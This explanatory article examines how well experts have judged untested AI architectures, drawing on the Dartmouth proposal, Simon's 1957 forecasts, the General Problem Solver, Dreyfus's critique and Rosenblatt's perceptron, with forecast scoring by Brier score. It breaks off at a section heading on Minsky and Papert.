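# How reliable expert judgment has been about whether untested AI architectures would work

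## What a design-stage claim is and how to judge one afterwards

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed many overall designs for intelligent machines. They have usually had to say what a design would do before anyone had built it, or when only a small version existed. How often these judgments turn out right matters because other people act on them before the designs can be fully tested. Funders have to choose between designs that exist only on paper, and safety researchers have to decide which kinds of system to study or warn against while there may still be time to build something else.

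The sums at stake are large. In March 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun raised $1.03 billion for his company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). The company was less than three months old and was promising to invent technology that copes with the real world better than ChatGPT does, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, reports that AMI is using LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LeCun considers large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Another company, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Rojas (2026) in *A San Francisco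 AI lab with a couple dozen staff*. It has a couple of dozen staff and a thesis about training large models on less data, but no product or revenue. Rojas also cites a count of more than 40 such research-first companies that had together raised over $40 billion since 2024, and a narrower count of 29 companies and $23 billion.

An *architecture* is the overall design of an AI system: its parts, how they represent information and how they learn or reason. Most architectures in the field's history belong to a few families. *Symbolic AI* applies explicit rules to symbols that people can read. A *neural network* consists of simple connected units and learns the strengths of their connections from data. *Deep learning* uses many layers of these units. A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to produce the whole range of human-like thought.

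A *design-stage claim* is a statement about what an architecture will do, made before anyone has built it or tested it at the scale the statement concerns. A prediction about a language model a hundred times larger than today's is therefore a design-stage claim, even though smaller ones already exist. A *capability claim* is a design-stage claim that an architecture will, or will not, be able to do certain tasks, and a *safety claim* is one that it will, or will not, behave in harmful ways. LeCun has made two capability claims, one in favour of world models and one against language models, and in principle both could be wrong.

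### Goal, architecture and date

Talk about a new design easily runs three statements together:

- the goal can be reached;
- this architecture will reach it;
- it will do so by this date.

The dated statement implies the other two, so a consistent person gives it the lowest probability. For example, someone might think it 95% likely that some machine can hold a conversation, 30% likely that a particular design will lead to one, and 10% likely that it will do so within ten years. A missed deadline is some evidence against the architecture, more so as the years go by, but much weaker evidence that the goal is impossible. If a machine with a different design reaches the goal, the people who backed the original design were right about the goal and wrong about the architecture.

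The founding document of artificial intelligence contains a claim about a goal and a claim about a date, which can be judged separately. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also thought that ten people could make "a significant advance" in one summer on one or more of the field's problems, such as getting machines to use language. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged the predictions very wrong and wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks. A judge in 2026, with language models in everyday use, would have to rate the conjecture about the goal much higher, but not the summer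 timetable.

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. *Timelines and outcome predictions* put dates on milestones, such as a machine passing the Turing test (holding a written conversation well enough to pass for a person) by 2000. *Scenarios* are conditional predictions, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. *Plans* are conditional on a decision to act. They predict that someone who carries out the plan will reach its goal, as in the proposal to get AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. *Issues and metastatements* cover obstacles to some or all approaches, and general statements about the field, such as the thesis that AI systems of almost any design will show certain potentially dangerous behaviours.

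A claim that a design will work is a plan in this sense, and Armstrong and colleagues class the Dartmouth proposal as one. A claim that a design won't work, like LeCun's about language models, belongs among the issues. Because a plan is conditional, it remains untested until somebody carries it out, and a project that ran out of money halfway has neither succeeded nor failed. Supporters of a failed design can always say that it needed more time or a bigger computer, so a workable rule is to judge a claim by what the system achieved with the resources its author originally asked for. If the author got those resources and the system still fell short, the claim was wrong, whatever a larger effort might have achieved.

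Another reason to treat dates separately is that some kinds of progress are harder to predict than others. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish *grind*, where enough work of a known kind will reach the goal, from *insight*, where someone must first have a new idea. Managers can often estimate grind reasonably well, at least for projects in which they are not directly involved, but hardly anyone can say when an idea will arrive. A new architecture normally needs both, and its designers may not know in what proportion.

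### Scoring a forecaster

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely will happen. The usual measure of the quality of such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its common form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

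Suppose that researchers propose ten designs and two of them work. A forecaster who gave every design the same chance would score as follows.

| Probability given to each design | Squared gap for each of the 2 that worked | Squared gap for each of the 8 that failed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

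The enthusiast, who says 90% every time, scores (2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.65. Someone who said 50% every time would do far better, with a score of 0.25. The best constant forecast is 20%, the actual success rate, which scores 0.16. In general, if a fraction *q* of the designs work and a forecaster always says *p*, the score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The cynic who always says 0% scores 0.20, which is better than the enthusiast but worse than someone who always says 20%.

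Saying 20% each time is an example of the *outside view*, a forecast based on how often similar projects succeeded rather than on the details of the one at hand. It is perfectly calibrated here, but it is little help to a funder who has to pick one of the ten designs, because it rates them all the same. A forecaster who could tell the designs apart, and gave 60% to each of the two that worked and 10% to each of the others, would score 0.04. We can therefore test expert judgment about architectures by checking whether knowledge of the details improves on 0.16, the score available to anyone who knew only the success rate.

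An investor who gives AMI a one-in-ten chance of succeeding may still buy shares if success would repay the money fifty times over, so the billion-dollar rounds of 2026 are poor evidence of how the investors rate its chances.

This is hard to apply to historical claims because researchers who made famous ones seldom gave a probability, so a judge who reads "I am convinced" as 90% is supplying the number. A single case is also weak evidence, since a calibrated person who says 90% is wrong one time in ten. Eight failures in ten such claims would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence, because if the designs were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in a million tries. But rival architectures often share an assumption and fail together, so ten claims about them provide less evidence than ten independent claims would.

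### When expert intuition deserves trust

Much of the argument for a new design rests on claims its author believes from experience but cannot prove. Psychologists have studied when such beliefs are reliable, and for a long time they seemed to disagree. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the disagreement to which experts they had studied. Researchers on decision-making had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly looked at people who work on stable problems, such as physicists. Shanteau argued that how well an expert performs depends heavily on the features of the task. The first two columns below list those features, as Armstrong and colleagues reproduce them, and the third applies them to a new AI architecture.

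| Good performance | Poor performance | Judging a new AI architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Dynamic stimuli | Mostly poor: the design may hold still, but computers, data and rival methods change while people build it |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Mixed: a program is a thing, but the question is how it will behave |
| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts disagree on stimuli | Poor: leading researchers disagree about what current systems can do |
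| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Poor for a new kind of design, better for a small change to a familiar one |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Good: most people in research expect many ideas to fail |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Poor: each new architecture is close to a one-off |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Poor: the verdict takes years and may never come |
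| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mixed: mathematics can settle some narrow properties, and the rest is opinion until someone runs tests |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Mixed: builders can test parts separately, but the parts may not work together |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Mostly poor: aids exist mainly for designs that people have already built at a smaller size |

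The placings in the third column are debatable, particularly the mixed ones. Armstrong and colleagues place AI prediction as a whole firmly on the side of poor performance, but they add that individual experts can improve their position, above all by breaking a problem into parts. That advice fits architectures well. Intuition can hardly answer "Will this system understand stories?", but an engineer might know from experience, or could check in a week, whether a memory component will still find the right item among a million.

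Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and an expert who has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. They mostly agreed on this, though they had expected not to, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent his documenting its successes. Following Herbert Simon, they treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot an infection before a blood test detects it. People who pick stocks do not meet the first condition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making is real but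 emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

A researcher judging a new architecture has uncertain regularities to rely on and poor feedback to learn from. There may be stable reasons why some designs work and others do not, but nobody has seen how a new kind of design behaves, so the researcher has to reason from older designs that resemble it to an unknown degree. In a whole career, a researcher might follow only a handful of architectures from proposal to verdict, and each verdict takes years to arrive and is usually disputed.

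The same researcher may be excellent at other things. Someone who has run thousands of small experiments on neural networks, and seen each result by the next morning, has had the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein say intuitive skill requires. That person may be able to tell from a glance at a graph why a program is failing to learn. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of strong and weak judgment in one person *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in most professions. In one of their examples, auditors may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. Professionals and those watching them have trouble seeing where the skill stops. A distinguished record in building AI systems is therefore weaker evidence for a forecast about an unbuilt one than it seems.

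Confidence does not help to find the boundary. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out, but the training school's results showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. People tend to feel certain about a story when its pieces fit together well, as the pieces of a carefully worked-out architecture do.

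Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who calls an environment "wicked" when its feedback teaches the wrong lesson. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease. Research funding can work in a similar way. If respected experts call a design hopeless, money and students go elsewhere, the design makes no progress, and the experts appear to have been right.

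### What distorts the record

The surviving evidence about old claims is skewed, partly by hindsight. People who know the outcome tend to think that participants should have foreseen it, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that people also misremember their own past predictions as having been right. Their remedy is to use only the words written at the time and to ask what a sensible reader could have known then. By this standard, they find the Dartmouth proposal fairly reasonable, though mistaken, because its authors had practical experience with computers, split the problem into parts and pointed to earlier successes.

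Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tried a similar exercise on himself. He guessed that if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and had mostly optimists to talk to, he might well have been swept up in the enthusiasm of the 1950s and 1960s. With more than 40 hours of reading, he thought he would probably have sided with the sceptics. He concedes that he cannot know, because he can't read the early critics without knowing what came next.

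Famous quotations are a different problem, because they survive whether or not they are sound. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying this. Two histories of AI report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal when the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation made up. The article is doubtful on other points too. Darrach misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also describes watching the robot search rooms for a block and push it off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, recalled that the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated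 anything for Darrach.

The denial does not fully settle the matter. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky recalled thinking at the time that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981. The journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* that, as he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". Minsky may have said something of the sort, perhaps not seriously, but that is too little evidence to score a forecaster on. A prediction Minsky published in 1967 is better evidence, and it was also optimistic. He wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

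The disputed *Life* quotation still circulates. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, attributes it to Minsky, gives 1978 as the due date and treats the case as closed. *This week in The History of AI*, an online history series, presents it as Minsky's bold claim without mentioning the dispute. Quotations also change as writers pass them on. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that, if people are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage (2001) dates the remark to 1967 and turns it into a prediction that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

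Experts' doubts about AI are less well recorded than their confident predictions. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would advance, and suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Shannon, a Dartmouth organiser who was among the doubtful, suggested at a 1961 panel discussion that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different type of computer from any then in existence. Muehlhauser found these remarks through a critic of AI who had cited them, and they are far less well known than the words that Minsky disowned. Collections of old forecasts are uneven in the same way. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the individual forecasts in the main database of AI timeline predictions to three groups of people. If mostly confident experts wrote down their expectations, the published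 record makes experts as a whole look more reckless than they were, though it may still fairly represent the people funders listened to.

A claim with a vague goal is hard to judge even when its wording is well established. There is no agreed test for Minsky's "substantially solved" or for Simon's 1957 forecast that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting from each claim the most reasonable version that evidence could contradict. They warn against the temptation to broaden an opponent's claim until it is false, or to narrow a friend's until it can't be refuted. One way to guard against this is to write down the test before looking up the result, using whatever the claimant said at the time would count as success, and to leave the claim unscored if the claimant didn't say.

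Claims from 2026 will pose the same difficulty. According to Bloomberg, AMI promises technology that is more capable in the real world than "existing AI products like ChatGPT". If the company's system in 2031 outperforms the ChatGPT of March 2026 but trails the ChatGPT of 2031, its backers and critics will be able to use that sentence to support opposite verdicts.

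## The General Problem Solver and the forecasts of 1957

The four men who proposed the Dartmouth workshop had good reasons for confidence in 1955. Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer, Shannon had founded information theory, and McCarthy and Minsky were mathematicians who had already worked on models of thinking. They were used to building a simple model of a complicated problem and extending it until it was useful. Armstrong and colleagues see an unstated outside view behind their optimism, in which intelligence looked like the kind of problem they had solved before. Computers were already doing calculations that had once taken highly trained people, so it was natural to think that something every child learns, such as understanding a sentence, would be no harder. Researchers learned only later that things people do without effort are often the hardest to program.

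Even so, a careful reader in 1955 could have found two weak points. First, the recent successes of logic and information theory might have been the easy part of the job. Second, the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

### How the programs worked

The first strong evidence for the Dartmouth conjecture came from Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who worked at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in symbolic logic by working backwards from the formula it had to prove to axioms or earlier theorems from which the formula would follow. To decide what to try, it used *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. Newell had learned about heuristics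 from the mathematician George Polya. As a student, he took every class Polya taught, according to *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992).

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to put mathematics on a logical footing. One of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned down a short article that listed the program as a co-author. The result was weaker evidence for heuristics than it seemed, because another program, by Hao Wang, proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without using any, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. A mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula in this part of logic is a theorem,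 so proving these theorems didn't require anything like insight.

The General Problem Solver (GPS), described in Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), was a bolder design because it separated the problem-solving method from the specific problem. A programmer describes a task as a set of *states*, the possible situations, and *operators*, the actions that turn one state into another. GPS then applies *means-ends analysis*, in which it compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks up an operator that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied in the present state, GPS sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can, and applies the same procedure to that subgoal.

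GPS solved a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A state records who is on each bank and where the boat is, and an operator is a crossing by one or two people. At the start, the difference from the goal is that all six people are on the wrong bank, and a crossing reduces it. The boat is then on the far side, so bringing it back becomes a subgoal, which requires someone to row it back. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings.

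| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC over | MMMC | CC |
| 2 | C back | MMMCC | C |
| 3 | CC over | MMM | CCC |
| 4 | C back | MMMC | CC |
| 5 | MM over | MC | MMCC |
| 6 | MC back | MMCC | MC |
| 7 | MM over | CC | MMMC |
| 8 | C back | CCC | MMM |
| 9 | CC over | C | MMMCC |
| 10 | C back | CC | MMMC |
| 11 | CC over | nobody | MMMCCC |

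People usually get stuck at the sixth crossing. Both legal moves there bring two people back, and one of them just undoes the fifth crossing. A program that only made moves that brought it closer to the goal would fail here, so a program has to be able to search. But the search is small, because only 16 legal positions can arise in the whole puzzle. A program with no guidance, which tried every legal move and kept a list of the positions it had visited, would also solve it almost at once.

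### Why small problems misled

Larger problems are different because the number of possible sequences multiplies at every step. Ten choices at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences. The table shows how long trying them all would take at a million a second, far faster than any 1950s computer could manage.

| Choices considered at each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 3.2 million years |
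| 3 | 0.06 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 2 | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |

Doubling the length of the problem turns an afternoon's work into millions of years. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further, but a program with heuristics that let it safely ignore eight of the ten choices at each step finishes in a second. This was the reasoning behind the approach. Newell and Simon (1976) later described intelligence in a system with limited resources as making "wise choices of what to do next".

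A heuristic that seems to discard options safely on short problems can fail on long ones. Suppose only one sequence of steps leads to the solution, and a heuristic keeps the right choice 95% of the time. The program will then solve 77% of five-step problems but only 36% of twenty-step ones (0.95⁵ and 0.95²⁰). If the heuristic fails on a short problem, the program can also go back and try everything it discarded, which it can't do on a long one. So a good record on puzzles with 16 positions gave almost no information about whether anyone would find heuristics good enough for chess, and none about whether heuristics for logic would work on anything else.

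### Four forecasts

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is an address Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon told the audience that machines could now think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his evidence. A program by Selfridge and Dinneen had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, the Logic Theorist had found proofs, another program played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed music that "a competent judge" found interesting. Simon warned that examples were "still very few". He then made four forecasts for the next ten years.

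| Within ten years | By November 1967 | By late 2026 | What achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | No | Yes, from 1997 | Symbolic search, but on a scale nobody had planned |
| A digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | No | Yes | Mostly neural networks |
| A digital computer will write music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value" | No | Largely, though the test is loose | Mostly neural networks |
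| Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or "qualitative statements" about such programs | No | No | – |

None of Simon's four 1957 forecasts came true by its date. He attached no probabilities to them, but if we read them as 90% forecasts, their Brier score is 0.81. All four assumed that heuristic search would keep improving at the pace of its first two or three years, so the mistakes weren't independent.

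The design deserves more credit for the chess forecast than for the others. In 1967 the best program could beat most casual players but was far from champion level. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*). It searched a tree of moves and scored positions by rules that people had written, so in a broad sense it was the kind of machine Simon had in mind. Newell, Shaw and Simon had noted that a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, and they wanted programs to be just as selective. Deep Blue examined 200 million moves a second, which made much of that selectivity unnecessary. Programs have since improved well beyond human level. According to ChessBase, their ratings have risen from about 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000.

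Simon was not alone in his optimism about chess. The day after the address, the chess columnist of The Spectator (1957) reported a friend's forecast that in ten years a machine would "make mincemeat" of the columnist. Experts also underestimated machines. Chess History's *Chess and Computers* quotes a 1989 interview in which Kasparov, asked whether a computer would one day be world champion, answered "Ridiculous!" Despite his expertise in chess, he did not foresee how good machines would become by 1997, when Deep Blue beat him in a match.

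In mathematics, enthusiasm at first exceeded the results. When Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed the proof. Dreyfus found it attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Symbolic search eventually produced a new result in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that people had posed in the 1930s. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which more than fulfilled the forecast. The systems that find such proofs are mainly neural networks, while symbolic programs check the steps.

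The music forecast is harder to judge because Simon didn't say which critics, or how many of them, would have to agree. By the 1990s, the composer David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence was writing pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners thought were by Bach. It worked largely by recombining fragments of existing scores, which is closer to symbolic AI than to a neural network, but it owed little to GPS. Today neural networks trained on recordings produce whole songs on request. Many people enjoy some of this music, but many critics dislike it on principle, so a strict judge could still count the forecast as unfulfilled.

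The forecast about psychology concerned a field that Simon and Newell were trying to change. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory to predict how a person would perform on a given task and to specify the processes involved. A program can do this, because researchers can compare its printed record of steps line by line with what a person says while working on the same problem. Newell and Simon made such comparisons for GPS and listed five places where it departed from one student's reasoning. In one, the student went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS could not do. Most psychologists have never written their theories as programs, though some still do.

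Richard Bellman, a mathematician known for his work on multistep decisions, quickly attacked the forecasts in a letter. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) sums up his verdict as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Newell had been cautious in 1955, when he called the mechanisms he was proposing for chess "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work". By 1958, with a chess program that still had bugs, he, Shaw and Simon were writing that the theorem and the music called for "only moderate extrapolation" from what existing programs could do. Their tone had become more confident after three years of working programs, but those programs could not support such extrapolation.

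### Dreyfus's critique and the field's reply

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI work, and he concluded that the researchers were taking completely the wrong approach. His report compared them to alchemists, who had early success extracting mercury from what looked like dirt and so kept trying to make gold for centuries.

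The report's survey of results found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, with quick success on easy cases followed by very little progress. The Newell, Shaw and Simon chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on translation, had explained why the early results misled people. Researchers had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. This mechanism differs from the growth of the search tree but leads to the same bad extrapolation.

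Dreyfus then tried to explain the pattern. He argued that people avoid large searches by doing things that the programs had no counterpart for.

- A chess player notices that a rook is undefended before starting to calculate. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board guide attention without the player considering each of them.
- A person solving a problem sees which features matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon had given a planning method to a program for logic problems by dividing twelve operators into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones, but they made the division themselves before the program ran. In the same way, whoever sets up the river puzzle for GPS has already decided that the boat matters and the weather doesn't.
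- A reader settles ambiguous words from context. In Bar-Hillel's example, a child finds his toy box and "the box was in the pen". Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

On this basis, Dreyfus expected computers to do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as logic, but to make little progress with chess and none with ordinary language or recognizing varied patterns. He thought the boundary "may be near" and that the long-term hope lay in "non-digital automata".

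Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, gave one of the fullest replies to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus relied on old papers from anthologies, and reported with some glee that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. He denied that the field was stagnating and saw its specialised technical work as a sign of maturity, as it had been in aviation, where the people solving the problems of supersonic flight could no longer build a whole aeroplane themselves. His best objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

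The strength of that objection depends on the problem. A million times the capacity lets a program look six steps further if it must consider ten choices at each step, but about twenty steps further if good heuristics have cut the choices to two. In chess, better pruning and vastly faster machines were together enough, and Dreyfus was wrong that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Papert's confidence about the wider field was also misplaced. According to the histories that Muehlhauser read, most researchers had begun to see by the early to mid 1970s how far they were from general intelligence.

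Dreyfus was right that relevance, context and ambiguity would be hard. The programs of his day could not handle them, and neither could later programs built from hand-written rules. He also noticed that, wherever anyone had compared the two, programs without heuristics did at least as well as those with them, and Deep Blue later supported this observation. But the limit he described applied only to a family of designs. According to Wollowski's *Alchemy and AI* (2024), neural networks by then outperformed people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, with problem solving the exception. The mathematical results of 2026 make that exception doubtful as well. All of these networks run on digital computers, and they easily handle Bar-Hillel's toy box example.

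Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's critique largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He argues that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with those methods. There is some support for this reading in the text. Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, and objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take too long. But he also wrote that machines able to handle everyday tasks "could not be digital computers", and he advised waiting for another kind of device. Armstrong and colleagues judge him by those words. It seems fair to credit his claim about what heuristic search could do and to count his claim about digital machines as false, because a funder who had followed his advice would have stopped paying for work on the hardware that eventually succeeded.

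### Whom to believe in 1965

Credentials were a misleading guide to who would be right. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by any reasonable standard available at the time, the Dartmouth group should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider with no technical background who insulted the people he criticised. Most outsiders who contradict a technical field are wrong, so an observer who ignored him was following a sensible rule.

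By 1965 an observer could judge the forecasts without relying on reputations, because the deadlines for several short-range promises had already passed. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. In 1957 another researcher had promised that in about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. Bar-Hillel thought in 1959 that five years was a better estimate, and that deadline had passed too. The predicted chess championship was two years away and, according to Dreyfus, no program could yet play at amateur level. Anyone could have checked these results without understanding how the programs worked, and they were enough to make the remaining dates very doubtful.

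Judging the architecture took more work, but anyone who asked how GPS's performance changed as problems got longer, and how much of each solution the programmers had supplied, would have had good reason to doubt that it would become a general problem solver. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who openly said he was no computer expert, disagreed with McCarthy and Minsky at the 1961 panel where Shannon also spoke. Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer could eventually read print faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

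Nobody could have known in 1965 whether some other design would succeed on the same machines. Shannon came closest to a balanced view, and Muehlhauser thinks his reputation then probably outweighed Simon's or Minsky's. Yet in 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, and nothing very spectacular in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He judged well how long things would take, but his hopes for the near future rested mainly on heuristic programming, which later proved the less successful design.

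## Perceptrons and the judgment that multilayer networks were sterile

When Shannon said in 1963 that he expected little from simulated nerve cells, the best-known attempt to build them was the *perceptron*, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Rosenblatt overestimated the perceptrons he knew how to train, and his critics Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert expected too little of the networks that came later.

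### Rosenblatt's machine and its publicity

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark I, the first important perceptron built in hardware. The machine filled a room and had 400 light sensors in a square "retina", 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed random wiring, and switched on if enough signals arrived. It then sent a signal to a response unit through a connection with an adjustable strength, or *weight*. The response unit added up the weighted signals and switched on if the total reached a threshold. Small motors set the weights by turning dials.

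To train it, an operator showed it a pattern and signalled whether the answer was right. A right answer changed nothing. After a wrong one, the machine adjusted each weight by

Δ*w* = *η*(*t* − *o*)*v*

where *v* is the signal on that connection (1 or 0), *o* is the response unit's output, *t* is the output it should have given and *η* is a small step size. Suppose two connections are active, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The total is 0.3, so the unit stays off. If it should have been on and the step is 0.1, the weights rise to 0.3 and 0.2, and next time the total reaches 0.5. Rosenblatt's *convergence theorem* guarantees that if any setting of the weights performs a classification, this rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe it at first and later said he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem leaves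 open which classifications have such a setting.

In July 1958, before the Mark I existed, Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), presented the project to the press in Washington. They showed a perceptron, simulated on an IBM 704, that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right and was correct 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". An article in The Conversation on AI's booms and busts repeats those words, along with the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied.

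The Times credited Rosenblatt himself with more modest forecasts. It reported him as saying that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and handle printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands. He called translating speech a difficult further step. He could be as excitable as the reporters in his own papers, writing in 1959 that the perceptron was "capable of having original ideas". Yet by 1962 he was complaining that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

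The forecasts credited to Rosenblatt look much better now than they did in the 1960s. Neural networks now recognise faces, read handwriting and translate speech, and he had set no date for these achievements. He was right about the goal and the broad family of designs, but the perceptron he knew how to train could not have done these things. It grouped patterns by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it treated a square and a triangle in the same place as similar, but two squares on opposite sides as unrelated.

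Rosenblatt admitted this in print from 1958 onward. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including how to train connections before the last layer. He used the phrase "most baffling impediments" only for two others, separating a figure from its background and recognising relations such as one object being inside another. Anyone deciding whether to fund him would have learned far more from his technical writing than from the press reports.

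### What Minsky and Papert proved

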